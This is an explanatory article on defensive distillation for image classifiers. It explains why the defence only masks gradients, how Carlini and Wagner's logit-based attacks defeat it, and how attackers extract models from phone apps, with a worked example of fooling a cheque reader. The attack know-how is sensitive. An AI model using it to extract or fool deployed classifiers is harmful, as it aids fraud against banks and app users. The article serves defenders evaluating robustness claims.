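# Security of distilled models after release: how distillation-based defences are attacked and what defenders can do

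## What distillation is and how it came to be used as a defence

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save money, because the student is usually much smaller than the teacher and runs on cheaper hardware, yet keeps most of the teacher's accuracy. Many of the language models released to the public are distilled. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models distilled from it.

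In 2015 a group of security researchers proposed a second use for distillation. They argued that a variant, defensive distillation, makes a model harder to fool with manipulated inputs, and their experiments seemed to support this. Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence within a year, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, but the belief that distillation protects a model has persisted even though the evidence for it has not held up. To judge that belief, readers need to know how distillation changes a model's outputs, which it does mostly through the model's last layer.

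### Classifiers, logits and softmax

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes: photographs into "car", "truck" and "carrot", say. A neural network that does this first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, its probability is

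$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the softmax temperature. In ordinary use $T$ is 1 and drops out of the formula. Suppose that a photograph of a car produces the logits 10, 5 and 1:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 0.9932 | 0.414 |
| Truck | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.322 |
| Carrot | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.264 |

At $T=1$ the exponentials in the softmax are $e^{10}$, $e^{5}$ and $e^{1}$, or roughly 22,026, 148 and 2.7, so the car gets nearly all the probability. At $T=20$ they are $e^{0.5}$, $e^{0.25}$ and $e^{0.05}$, or roughly 1.65, 1.28 and 1.05. Changing the temperature changes the gaps between the classes' probabilities but not their order. As $T$ grows without limit, all the probabilities approach $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of classes (here one third each).

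### Knowledge distillation

Distillation works because of the small numbers in the table. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a good classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a many times larger chance than of being a carrot. The correct label, "car", doesn't include this information, so a student learns which classes are similar from the teacher's probabilities.

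At $T=1$, the useful differences are between probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore raised the teacher's temperature until its probabilities were soft enough, and trained the student at the same temperature to reproduce them. These target probabilities are called soft labels. After training, the student runs at $T=1$.

Where the correct labels are available too, the student can learn from both. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then a weighted sum:

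$$L = T^2\,H(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}) + \lambda\,H(y, q^{(1)})$$

Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $y$ is the correct label, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a mismatch between two distributions. The paper reports its best results with a fairly small weight $\lambda$ on the correct labels. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the first term (the rates at which the loss changes as the student's scores change), which shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$. The paper also shows that when $T is large compared with the logits and each set of logits averages zero, the gradient for each student logit $z_i$ is approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's corresponding logit and $N$ is the number of classes. The student is then in effect copying the teacher's logits.

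On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft labels at $T=20$. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data used to train a student. The student's bias towards the class "3" was far too low, but after they raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

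Distillation covers a wider range of methods for language models. In a February 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies transfer capabilities from large, expensive teacher models to smaller student models with little loss of performance. Some developers train the student on the teacher's internal activations, while others use only the teacher's inputs and outputs.

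### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who set out the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong class $l$, find the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong answer and still leaves a valid image:

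$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values. They found a change that was hard to see for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration a set of unrelated photographs all came out as "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes around one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

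What matters, then, is the direction of the change, and an attacker who has the model can compute a good direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ is the training loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast that loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, these changes shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes only slightly. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, one network got 89.4% of the altered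 digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Researchers are still trying to explain adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines them in much the same way, as natural-looking inputs made by small, well-crafted changes to real ones.

### Defensive distillation

If attackers follow gradients, one possible defence is to make the gradients small. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to do this with distillation. Their procedure has four steps:

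1. Train a teacher on the training data and its correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher over the same training data, still at $T$, and record the probabilities it gives to each class.
3. Train a student with the same architecture, also at $T$, using those probabilities as labels in place of the correct classes.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the student into service.

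This is close to the procedure for compression, with two differences. The student is as large as the teacher, because the aim is resilience. The teacher is also trained at the high temperature, whereas in ordinary distillation the developer can raise a finished teacher's temperature to produce the labels.

Distillation was expected to protect the student for two reasons, the first of which concerns the labels. A hard label pushes the probability of every wrong class towards zero, even for an ambiguous image. If the teacher instead gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1, the student learns that the two digits look alike and is under less pressure to fit each training image too tightly. Its outputs should therefore change more smoothly around the images it has seen.

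The other reason is mathematical. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the logit of class $i$ changes with one input feature $x_k$, such as a single pixel. The probability of that class then changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x_k} = \frac{q_i}{T}\Big(g_i - \sum_l q_l\,g_l\Big)$$

Papernot and colleagues noted that $T$ is in the denominator and concluded that, for given logits, a higher temperature makes the model less sensitive to its inputs.

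This does not always hold, because the probabilities in the formula also depend on $T$. In the car photograph, if a pixel raises the car's logit relative to the other two, the car's probability rises at a rate of 0.0068 per unit of logit at $T=1$ and 0.0121 at $T=20$, so here the higher temperature makes the output nearly twice as sensitive. The rate is lower at $T=1$ because the softmax already puts 99% on one class, and small changes in the logits barely change the probabilities. A small gradient can therefore come from a very confident model as well as from a smooth one.

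The argument has a further gap, because the formula describes a model at temperature $T$ but the deployed model runs at temperature 1. The authors' intuition was that training encodes the low sensitivity in the weights, so it persists when the temperature is reset, which changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes. They acknowledged that "further formal analysis is needed" and left it to future work. They also acknowledged that a perfectly trained student would reproduce its teacher, so any advantage the student has over the teacher depends on imperfect training.

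### The 2015 experiments

The measured results looked excellent. The researchers used two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the second of which holds small colour photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "frog". They drew 100 test images from each collection and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other classes, making 900 attempts per model. Their attack computed the gradients of the model's outputs, ranked the input features by how much each would help to reach the chosen class, and set the most helpful ones to an extreme value, repeating this until the classification changed. It stopped after changing 112 features, about 14% of the pixels in an MNIST digit, because the researchers judged that people would notice anything larger.

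Papernot and colleagues report these success rates for the attacker:

| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for CIFAR-10, 89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at $T=20$.) At $T=100$ the attack on MNIST reached about four of its 900 targets. At every temperature, distillation lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes raised accuracy.

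Distillation at $T=1$ did almost nothing for MNIST and, if anything, slightly harmed CIFAR-10, so the protection came from raising the temperature. The gains level off at high temperatures, which the paper attributes to the soft labels being unable to get much softer. On CIFAR-10 the average top probability was 0.72 at $T=1$, 0.14 at $T=20$ and 0.11 at $T=40$, and the minimum for ten classes is 0.1. In a control experiment, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time against an MNIST network trained on fixed labels of 0.9 for the correct class and a small equal value for each of the others. Softening the labels uniformly was evidently no substitute for a teacher's probabilities.

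Gradients fell along with the success rates. Without distillation, 4,763 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient above 0.001. At $T=100$, only 172 did, and 7,908 had an average below $10^{-40}$, which the 32-bit arithmetic used in the experiments can barely represent. Such small gradients are odd for a classifier that is about as accurate as before. The model's average confidence in correct answers also rose, from about 72% after distillation at $T=1$ to 81% at $T=20$.

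The team also measured robustness more directly by estimating the average share of features an attacker must change. This share rose from 1.55% to 13.79% for MNIST at $T=20$, and from 0.39% to 2.56% for CIFAR-10 at $T=50$. The 13.79% figure is just below the limit at which the attack stopped in the main experiment, so it may reflect that limit as much as the model's robustness.

All of this evidence came from a single attack, which was guided by the gradients that the defence had shrunk. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a second attack, the fast gradient sign method, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at $T=100$, but this attack also follows gradients. Neither test involved an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The 2015 paper did consider an attacker who knows about the distillation,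 but its conclusion that "it is not clear how he could exploit this" did not hold up.

### Compression and defence in one product

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that defensive distillation uses the same architecture for teacher and student because, unlike ordinary distillation, it does not aim to reduce computation. A developer could still use a smaller network in step 3. Ordinary distillation already trains the student on soft labels at a high temperature and runs it at 1, so a developer who compresses a classifier in the standard way has done most of defensive distillation without intending to. The only remaining step is to train the teacher at the high temperature as well.

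Several papers use distillation both to shrink a model and to defend it. *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (2022) applies the method to wireless networks, where a model estimates how the radio channel distorts a signal. A large teacher trains a smaller student for use in base stations. *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) also uses a larger teacher and a smaller student, and adds an assistant network to make the student more robust. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) says the second model has "smaller size, better robustness and smaller computational complexity", but also reports that attacks had shown the gain in robustness to be insignificant.

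The 2015 experiments, which reported a drop in attack success from 95.89% to 0.45%, used students of the same size as their teachers. They do not show whether a smaller student is also harder to attack. This limit matters because a seller who distils a model to compress it might cite those figures as evidence of security. Such a claim would be attractive, since defences usually reduce accuracy or increase running time, while a small distilled model is cheaper to run than the model it replaces.

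A vendor's claim that a model was "distilled for robustness" is harder to check because it could refer to defensive distillation or to robust distillation, the subject of *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), which trains the student on adversarial examples. With language models, the term "defensive distillation" may not apply at all. Papernot and colleagues designed the defence for classifiers with a softmax output, and wrote that other tasks would need some substitute for the class probabilities. A language model picks each next word through a softmax, but a student trained only on its teacher's written answers isn't given the teacher's probabilities, so there are no soft labels and no temperature to raise.

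Some researchers still recommend defensive distillation. In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a review that draws on 78 studies, Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026) call it "a powerful tool for improving the reliability and safety of AI systems", especially in autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and financial forecasting. They describe the student as imitating "a more complex model", which conflates distillation for compression with distillation for defence. Yet in their comparison of defences, they rate its resilience to adaptive attacks as low and list an accuracy of 60% on MNIST under Carlini and Wagner's attack. When they discuss that comparison, they call the defence "easily circumvented by stronger attacks".

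## Establishing what an attacker can reach once the model is released

Both attacks in the early tests of defensive distillation needed the model's gradients. Anyone can compute gradients from a downloaded model, but a web service that returns only an answer does not reveal them. A developer therefore has to decide which attackers to test against before a test result means much. For a released model, this description of the attacker, which security engineers call a threat model, should specify what the attacker wants, what access they have, what they know about the defence, and how many queries they can make or how much they can change the input.

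### Describing the attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an official taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An integrity violation makes the model give wrong answers, for example by using adversarial examples. A privacy compromise reveals something about the training data or the model itself, so this category includes model extraction (copying a model by querying it). An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system, for example through inputs that waste its time and energy. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions.

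Papernot and colleagues designed defensive distillation only to prevent wrong answers. A buyer who hears that distillation "protects" a model should ask the vendor what it protects against.

The taxonomy also lists what attackers may be able to control. After release, the relevant abilities are changing inputs, querying the model and reading its replies, and sometimes altering the model. Control over training data, labels or source code matters mostly before release.

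In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. An attacker who has the weights but not the training data is grey-box. Research on adversarial examples often uses "white-box" more loosely, for any attacker who has the weights. The looser usage is more convenient for judging distillation, because an attacker needs the weights to compute gradients but doesn't need the training data.

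Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they require only the interface that ordinary customers use. That makes sense for hosted services, but for phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite ranking in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI. An attacker can install an app on their own phone and extract the model. Feeding a doctored image to somebody else's phone is harder because the owner normally controls its inputs.

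Every measured success rate depends on the limits placed on the attacker. A model that withstood the 2015 attack, which could alter at most 112 features, might fail against an attacker who could alter 150. A limit on queries constrains only attackers of hosted models. Someone who has the weights can run the model as often as their hardware allows, without the developer seeing any of it.

### What each form of release exposes

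Downloadable weights give an attacker the most access. The attacker can compute gradients, fail many times in private, and use an attack in public only once it works.

A model inside an app or device is in a similar position, although the attacker has to get it out first. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers steal on-device models, illustrate the contest with a health app that diagnoses skin cancer and other conditions:

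1. The attacker downloads the app and unpacks it, but the developer has encrypted the model file.
2. The attacker runs the app and looks for the decrypted model in the phone's memory, but the developer has confined it to a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that other software cannot read.
3. The attacker watches the traffic between the protected and unprotected parts of the phone for clues about the model, but the developer has randomised it.
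4. The attacker feeds the model chosen inputs and trains a copy on its answers, but the developer has made some of the answers misleading.

If a developer wins the first three rounds, the attacker has roughly the same access as any customer of a hosted service, but few products get that far. Nayan and colleagues tried published attacks and defences on real models and found that some performed worse than their papers had reported, and that running them could take a lot of computation and power. Trusted execution environments also have trouble using a phone's graphics processor, which many apps rely on for speed.

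Mobile file formats used to offer some incidental protection. They are built for running a model and do not support the calculation of gradients, and many of them store each weight as a small integer to save space. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, explain why this rounding, called quantisation, is not a security measure. The file has to include a scale $s$ and an offset $z$ so that the phone can interpret the stored integer $w_q$, and anyone else can use them to recover the approximate weight:

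$$w \approx s\,(w_q - z)$$

With $s = 0.02$ and $z = 10$, for instance, a weight of 1.003 becomes the integer 60, and the formula turns 60 back into 1.00. The error is at most half of $s$, unless the original weight lay outside the range the integers can represent. The attacker can then rebuild the model in a format that supports gradients.

A hosted model keeps its weights on the developer's servers, so an attacker has to work from its replies. Class probabilities reveal the most, because they show whether a change to the input has brought the model closer to a mistake even when its answer stays the same. A label alone shows an effect only when the answer changes. Text falls somewhere in between, because it contains no class probabilities but a long answer can teach a student model a great deal. Training a student on another developer's outputs without permission is called unauthorised distillation.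 *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, rates the difficulty of copying a model through queries as low to moderate, and the attack as relatively easy where the developer has set no access controls or query limits. An attacker can also safely test attacks on the copy before using them on the original.

| Form of release | Causing an error | Copying the model | Learning about the training data | What the developer can still change |
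|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Follow the gradients | Download it | Study the weights and outputs without limit | Nothing in existing copies |
| Inside an app or device | Extract the model, then follow the gradients | Extract the file, or read it from memory | As above, after extraction | Future versions |
| Hosted, returns probabilities | Watch the probabilities move, or prepare the attack on a surrogate model | Train a copy on the probabilities | Look for clues in the model's confidence | The model, its outputs and the query limits |
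| Hosted, returns labels | Search for inputs where the label flips, or use a surrogate | Train a copy on the labels, with less to learn from each query | Look for clues in right and wrong answers | The model, its outputs and the query limits |
| Hosted, returns text | Search for prompts that produce the unwanted answer | Train a student on the answers | Prompt the model to repeat text from its training | The model, its outputs and the query limits |

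The table lists what an attacker can try, and some attempts fail. Guyomard and colleagues had the complete weights of an image classifier and still could not reconstruct what its training images looked like. They suspect that the images in each class were too varied.

### Models found in phone apps

Several teams have downloaded apps in bulk to see how well developers protect the models inside. Nayan and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which researchers collected 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models, only 19.2% of which were encrypted.

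Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores and found models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of these apps (41%) the models had no encryption, so stealing one took little more than unpacking the app. Protection was much less common on Google Play, where 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, than in the two Chinese stores, where 59% and 66% did. Counted by model instead of by app, 4,254 of 6,522 were unprotected. (That is 65%, although the paper gives 77%.)

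The same team then tried to recover encrypted models. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so the team ran the apps on their own phones and searched the memory. They selected 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29, and recovered models from 18. This is 62% of the apps where the feature ran and 22% of those selected. The 22% figure probably understates the danger. Some of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account to run the model, which the researchers couldn't provide but a local criminal could. Developers also share models, and the ones that Sun and colleagues recovered appeared in 347 apps.

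Encrypting the file, then, mostly delays an attacker. Later tools have automated more of the work. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a tool called DeMistify extracts models from apps together with the code that uses them, and ran 82.73% of the models.

Apple's own software has had less scrutiny than third-party apps. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems and found readable parameters in 368. The true number may be somewhat lower because their test was permissive. It passed 43 of the 281 raw weight files in that count even though all the values sampled from them were identical. They also converted 155 compiled models, which Apple's desktop tools could not previously open, into a form those tools can load and run.

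Two studies tested whether an attacker who has extracted a model can also fool it, which the findings above don't show. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found 267 models in 101 Android apps and attacked 10 of the apps. They fooled all 10 apps at least some of the time, but only 23% of their altered inputs led to a wrong answer.

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, improved the method. Many app developers start from a public, ready-trained model and adjust it for their own task. The researchers compared each extracted model with the public ones to identify its origin, trained a small two-class model from the same starting point, and prepared adversarial examples on that. They never needed gradients from the app's own model. The attack succeeded on 38 of 53 apps, and three of them show how much the success rate varied:

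- A skin cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered images of melanoma.
- A traffic sign app misread 38 of 50 altered stop signs.
- An app that reads banknotes aloud to blind users got 28 of 50 wrong, and in one case took a 500-rupee note for a 2,000-rupee note.

The 38 of 53 figure covers only apps whose models had a public ancestor, so it is not the share of all AI apps that attackers can fool. Huang and Chen began with 394 apps that contained models, set aside 280 that used only Google's standard vision models, and kept 53 of the rest. An attack counted as a success if the altered images could fool the app without people noticing the change. When an attack failed, it was often because the list of class names was missing or a rare task had too little training data. A more determined attacker might overcome either problem.

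Huang and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey against assuming that a product can be exploited just because its model is exposed. An attacker may have the weights and still be unable to get an altered image in front of the victim's camera. This objection is fair when the attacker and the user are different people, as with the skin cancer app, but it is much weaker when the user is the attacker, as is usual with fraud checks, face recognition for loans and content filters.

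### What the attacker knows, and what the developer can still change

Attackers are likely to find out that a model was distilled. The procedure has been public since 2015, and a vendor who advertises a model as "distilled for robustness" reveals that the defence was used. An attacker with the weights can also see that the gradients have almost vanished, as they did in the 2015 networks, and try another attack.

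Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. A distilled model has no key, and the nearest thing it has to a secret is its training temperature, which an attacker with the finished weights does not need. Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks in their definition of white-box attacks, and explain that white-box analysis is mainly meant to test a system against the worst case. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* also advises developers to evaluate on-device models with white-box methods.

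Testing this way takes little extra work for the developer, who already has the weights. The developer also learns about weaker attackers, because someone with the weights can use every black-box method too. A model that withstands a thorough search by an informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

The developer's options after release depend on where the model runs. If a weakness turns up in downloadable weights, the developer can take down the download page and publish a better version, but neither step changes the copies people have already downloaded. Apps are easier to correct because the next update can replace the model, but the attacker still has the old one and can keep studying it.

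Old models also tend to stay in use. Some of Apple's models change only when the user updates the whole operating system, while others download separately. Agyemang and colleagues found six text-message filter models on an iPhone X running iOS 16.7, four of which were byte-for-byte identical to files in iOS 26.1. An attack developed on the old phone would work on the new system wherever it still uses those files.

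The developer of a hosted model can monitor queries for attacks and respond quickly by replacing the model, returning less detail or cutting off a suspicious customer. The attacker still keeps every answer collected so far, along with any copy trained on them. Replacing the model may stop adversarial examples made for the old version from working, but the developer has to test whether it does.

### Evidence on named products

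Attacks on real products are well documented. Guyomard and colleagues extracted the model that Google's SafetyCore service uses to detect nudity on Android phones, and made small changes to harmless images that caused Google Messages to blur them. On a test version of iOS with its protections disabled, Agyemang and colleagues edited 16 bytes of a model that predicts whom the user will contact, which changed its output for 7 of 8 test inputs. They told Apple about a crash and two leaks of internal information, and Apple replied that none of the three crossed a security boundary. Their reports did not cover the 16-byte edit or the fact that the model's weights could be read.

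These cases show that attackers can reach and manipulate commercial models, but they are not evidence about defensive distillation. The hosted services that researchers attacked in 2016 and 2017 did not use it. The surveys of phone apps classify models by file format, framework and encryption, not by training method. A model file stores layers and weights and usually records little about the training procedure, so the thousands of models that researchers have extracted could include a defensively distilled one that nobody noticed.

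The case against defensive distillation therefore rests on laboratory models, for which researchers know exactly how the training was done. A commercial system could be harder to attack, because it may check its inputs or combine several models, or easier, because a smaller student may behave differently from the full-sized ones in the 2015 experiments. Nobody outside the company can say which without testing the product itself. The lack of a publicly known break is very little evidence that a vendor's distilled model is secure, because quite possibly no one has tried to break it.

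### A cheque reader in three forms

Suppose a company distils a small classifier that reads the handwritten digits on cheques, one at a time, and sells it to banks. A fraudster wants a cheque for 100 to read as 700, so the classifier has to mistake a 1 for a 7. The fraudster writes the cheque, so they control the input. The perturbation budget is small because any extra marks must look innocent to a bank clerk and survive being photographed.

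If the model is sold as an app, the fraudster can extract it, follow its gradients and try thousands of variants at home. If the bank accepts whatever amount the phone reports, the fraudster can skip this and tamper with the app or the model to report any amount. The bank can stop a false amount from being accepted by reading the image again on its own server. But if the server runs the same model, the fraudster has an exact copy to practise on, and the server will misread any image that the phone misreads. The closest real case is the banknote app, which misread 28 of 50 altered notes.

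**If the model is sold as a service that returns probabilities**, the fraudster no longer has gradients but can estimate them. If each digit is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, they can submit the original, then brighten one pixel at a time and record how the probability of a 7 changes. One complete estimate takes 785 queries, one for the original and one for each of the 784 pixels. With a limit of 100 queries a day, one estimate takes about eight days, and the attack may need many. Training a surrogate on the replies could be quicker. The company's query limit matters a great deal here, but it would have no effect on a fraudster who had extracted the model from the app.

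**If the model is sold as a service that returns only labels**, most small changes to the input produce the same reply, "1", and the fraudster learns almost nothing from them. With ten possible answers, a reply carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information. The fraudster can still search for the point where the label changes, or train a surrogate on the labels, but either will usually take more queries.

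Removing the probabilities makes the classifier less useful to honest customers, because banks want to know when it is unsure so that a clerk can look at the cheque. The company could apply the threshold itself and return "refer to a clerk" whenever the top probability is too low. The bank would still know which cheques need a clerk, and the fraudster would have eleven possible answers to learn from instead of ten.

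## Testing the defence against an attacker who has the weights

A fraudster who extracts the cheque reader from its app can compute the model's gradients. If the company used defensive distillation, nearly all of them will be zero, and anyone who tests the model before release will see the same. Small changes to an image can still change the answer, but the computer has rounded the gradients that would reveal them to zero. Zero gradients therefore don't prove that the model resists such changes. Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence hides the gradients that attacks use, but leaves the decision boundary (the border between images that get one answer and images that get another) about as close to the inputs as before.

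### Why the older attacks fail

When a network trains at temperature $T$, the softmax divides every logit by $T$, so the network learns to produce logits about $T$ times larger to match its labels. After training, the temperature is set to 1 and the logits are no longer divided. The softmax then saturates, giving one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the rest almost exactly 0. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T=100$, about 83 times as large.

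A classifier with only two classes is enough to see what this does to an attack. Suppose that the correct class's logit exceeds the other by 5 for some image, and that an attacker can close this gap at a rate of 10 per unit of distance by which they move the image. Distillation at $T=100$ multiplies both numbers by 100:

| | Ordinary network | Distilled, run at T = 1 | Distilled, logits divided by 100 |
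|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Slope (change in gap per unit of distance) | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.0067 | about $e^{-500}$, stored as 0 | 0.0067 |
| Size of the loss gradient (probability × slope) | 0.067 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Distance to the boundary (gap ÷ slope) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent a positive number much smaller than $10^{-45}$. Since $e^{-500}$ is about $10^{-217}$, the computer stores it as zero, and an attack that follows the loss gradient has no gradient to use. The image is still no safer, because the slope grew along with the gap and the attacker still has to move the image by only 0.5. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the old gradient.

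The example assumes that the slope stays constant on the way to the boundary, which is roughly true of real networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) took 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and followed the straight line from each image to its adversarial version. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9.

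If saturation explains the protection, the teacher should be unnecessary, because high-temperature training alone produces large logits. Ziv Katzir and Yuval Elovici tested this in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* by training a single network at a high temperature, with no teacher, and then setting the temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as one trained with defensive distillation.

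### The modified attack

The attack that Papernot and colleagues used in 2015 scores pairs of pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's output and lower the others. The scores can come from either the softmax outputs or the logits. For the distilled networks, the researchers used the softmax outputs, as they later told Carlini and Wagner, so saturation affected the scores.

This attack still fails when it uses the logits, because it treats every change in a logit as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but also raise the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack doesn't select that pixel, even though the unlikely class would still have practically no probability. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences about 100-fold. An attack can therefore fail on a distilled model even when the model's gradients are intact.

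Carlini and Wagner made three changes. They divided the logits by $T$ and worked with the resulting probabilities, replaced the scoring rule, and chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair. Their rule selects the pixel

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left( 2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p} \right), \qquad \hat F = \mathrm{softmax}(Z/T)$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits and $t$ for the target class. This is simpler than it looks. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the sum drops out. The attack just picks whichever pixel raises the target's probability fastest.

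The modified attack produced the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time against an MNIST network distilled at $T=100$, the setting at which the original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time. It changed 36.4 pixels on average (4.7% of the image), well below the 112 that the 2015 experiments allowed. It also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100. The same attack succeeded only 86% of the time against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels on average. The two researchers had tuned the attack to distilled networks and acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair, so the difference doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker.

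### The attack on the logits

The modified attack was a repair of an existing method. In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner built a stronger one from scratch. It looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that produces the target class $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

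The first term keeps the change small. The second compares the target's logit with the largest of the others, and falls to zero or below once the target is ahead. It stops falling when the target's lead reaches $\kappa$, which was 0 in these tests, so pushing an image further past the boundary did not reduce it further. Because $f$ uses the logits directly, softmax saturation does not affect it.

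The weight $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search stays at the original image, and if it is too large, the attack produces the wrong answer with a bigger change than it needs. The two researchers searched for the best $c$ in 20 rounds, each with up to 10,000 small steps. They kept every pixel between black and white by writing the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and adjusting $w$ instead of the pixels. They also started from several random points near the image, since a search from only one can get stuck.

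Carlini and Wagner had compared seven versions of the attack's loss term $f$ on ordinary networks before choosing one based on logits. Cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended, performed worst and needed changes to the image up to three times as large as the best version did. Its gradient was about a millionth in size near the original image but about a half near the boundary, so no single value of the weight $c$ suited the whole search. Saturation therefore already hindered attacks on ordinary networks, and distillation makes it extreme.

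The paper has one version of the attack for each of three measures of distance. $L_0$ counts the pixels changed, $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. All three succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. That sounds conclusive, but the paper counts an attack as successful however much it had to change the image. The distances are more informative. These are the averages for a randomly chosen wrong class:

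| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed ($L_0$) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance ($L_2$) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to a pixel ($L_\infty$) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

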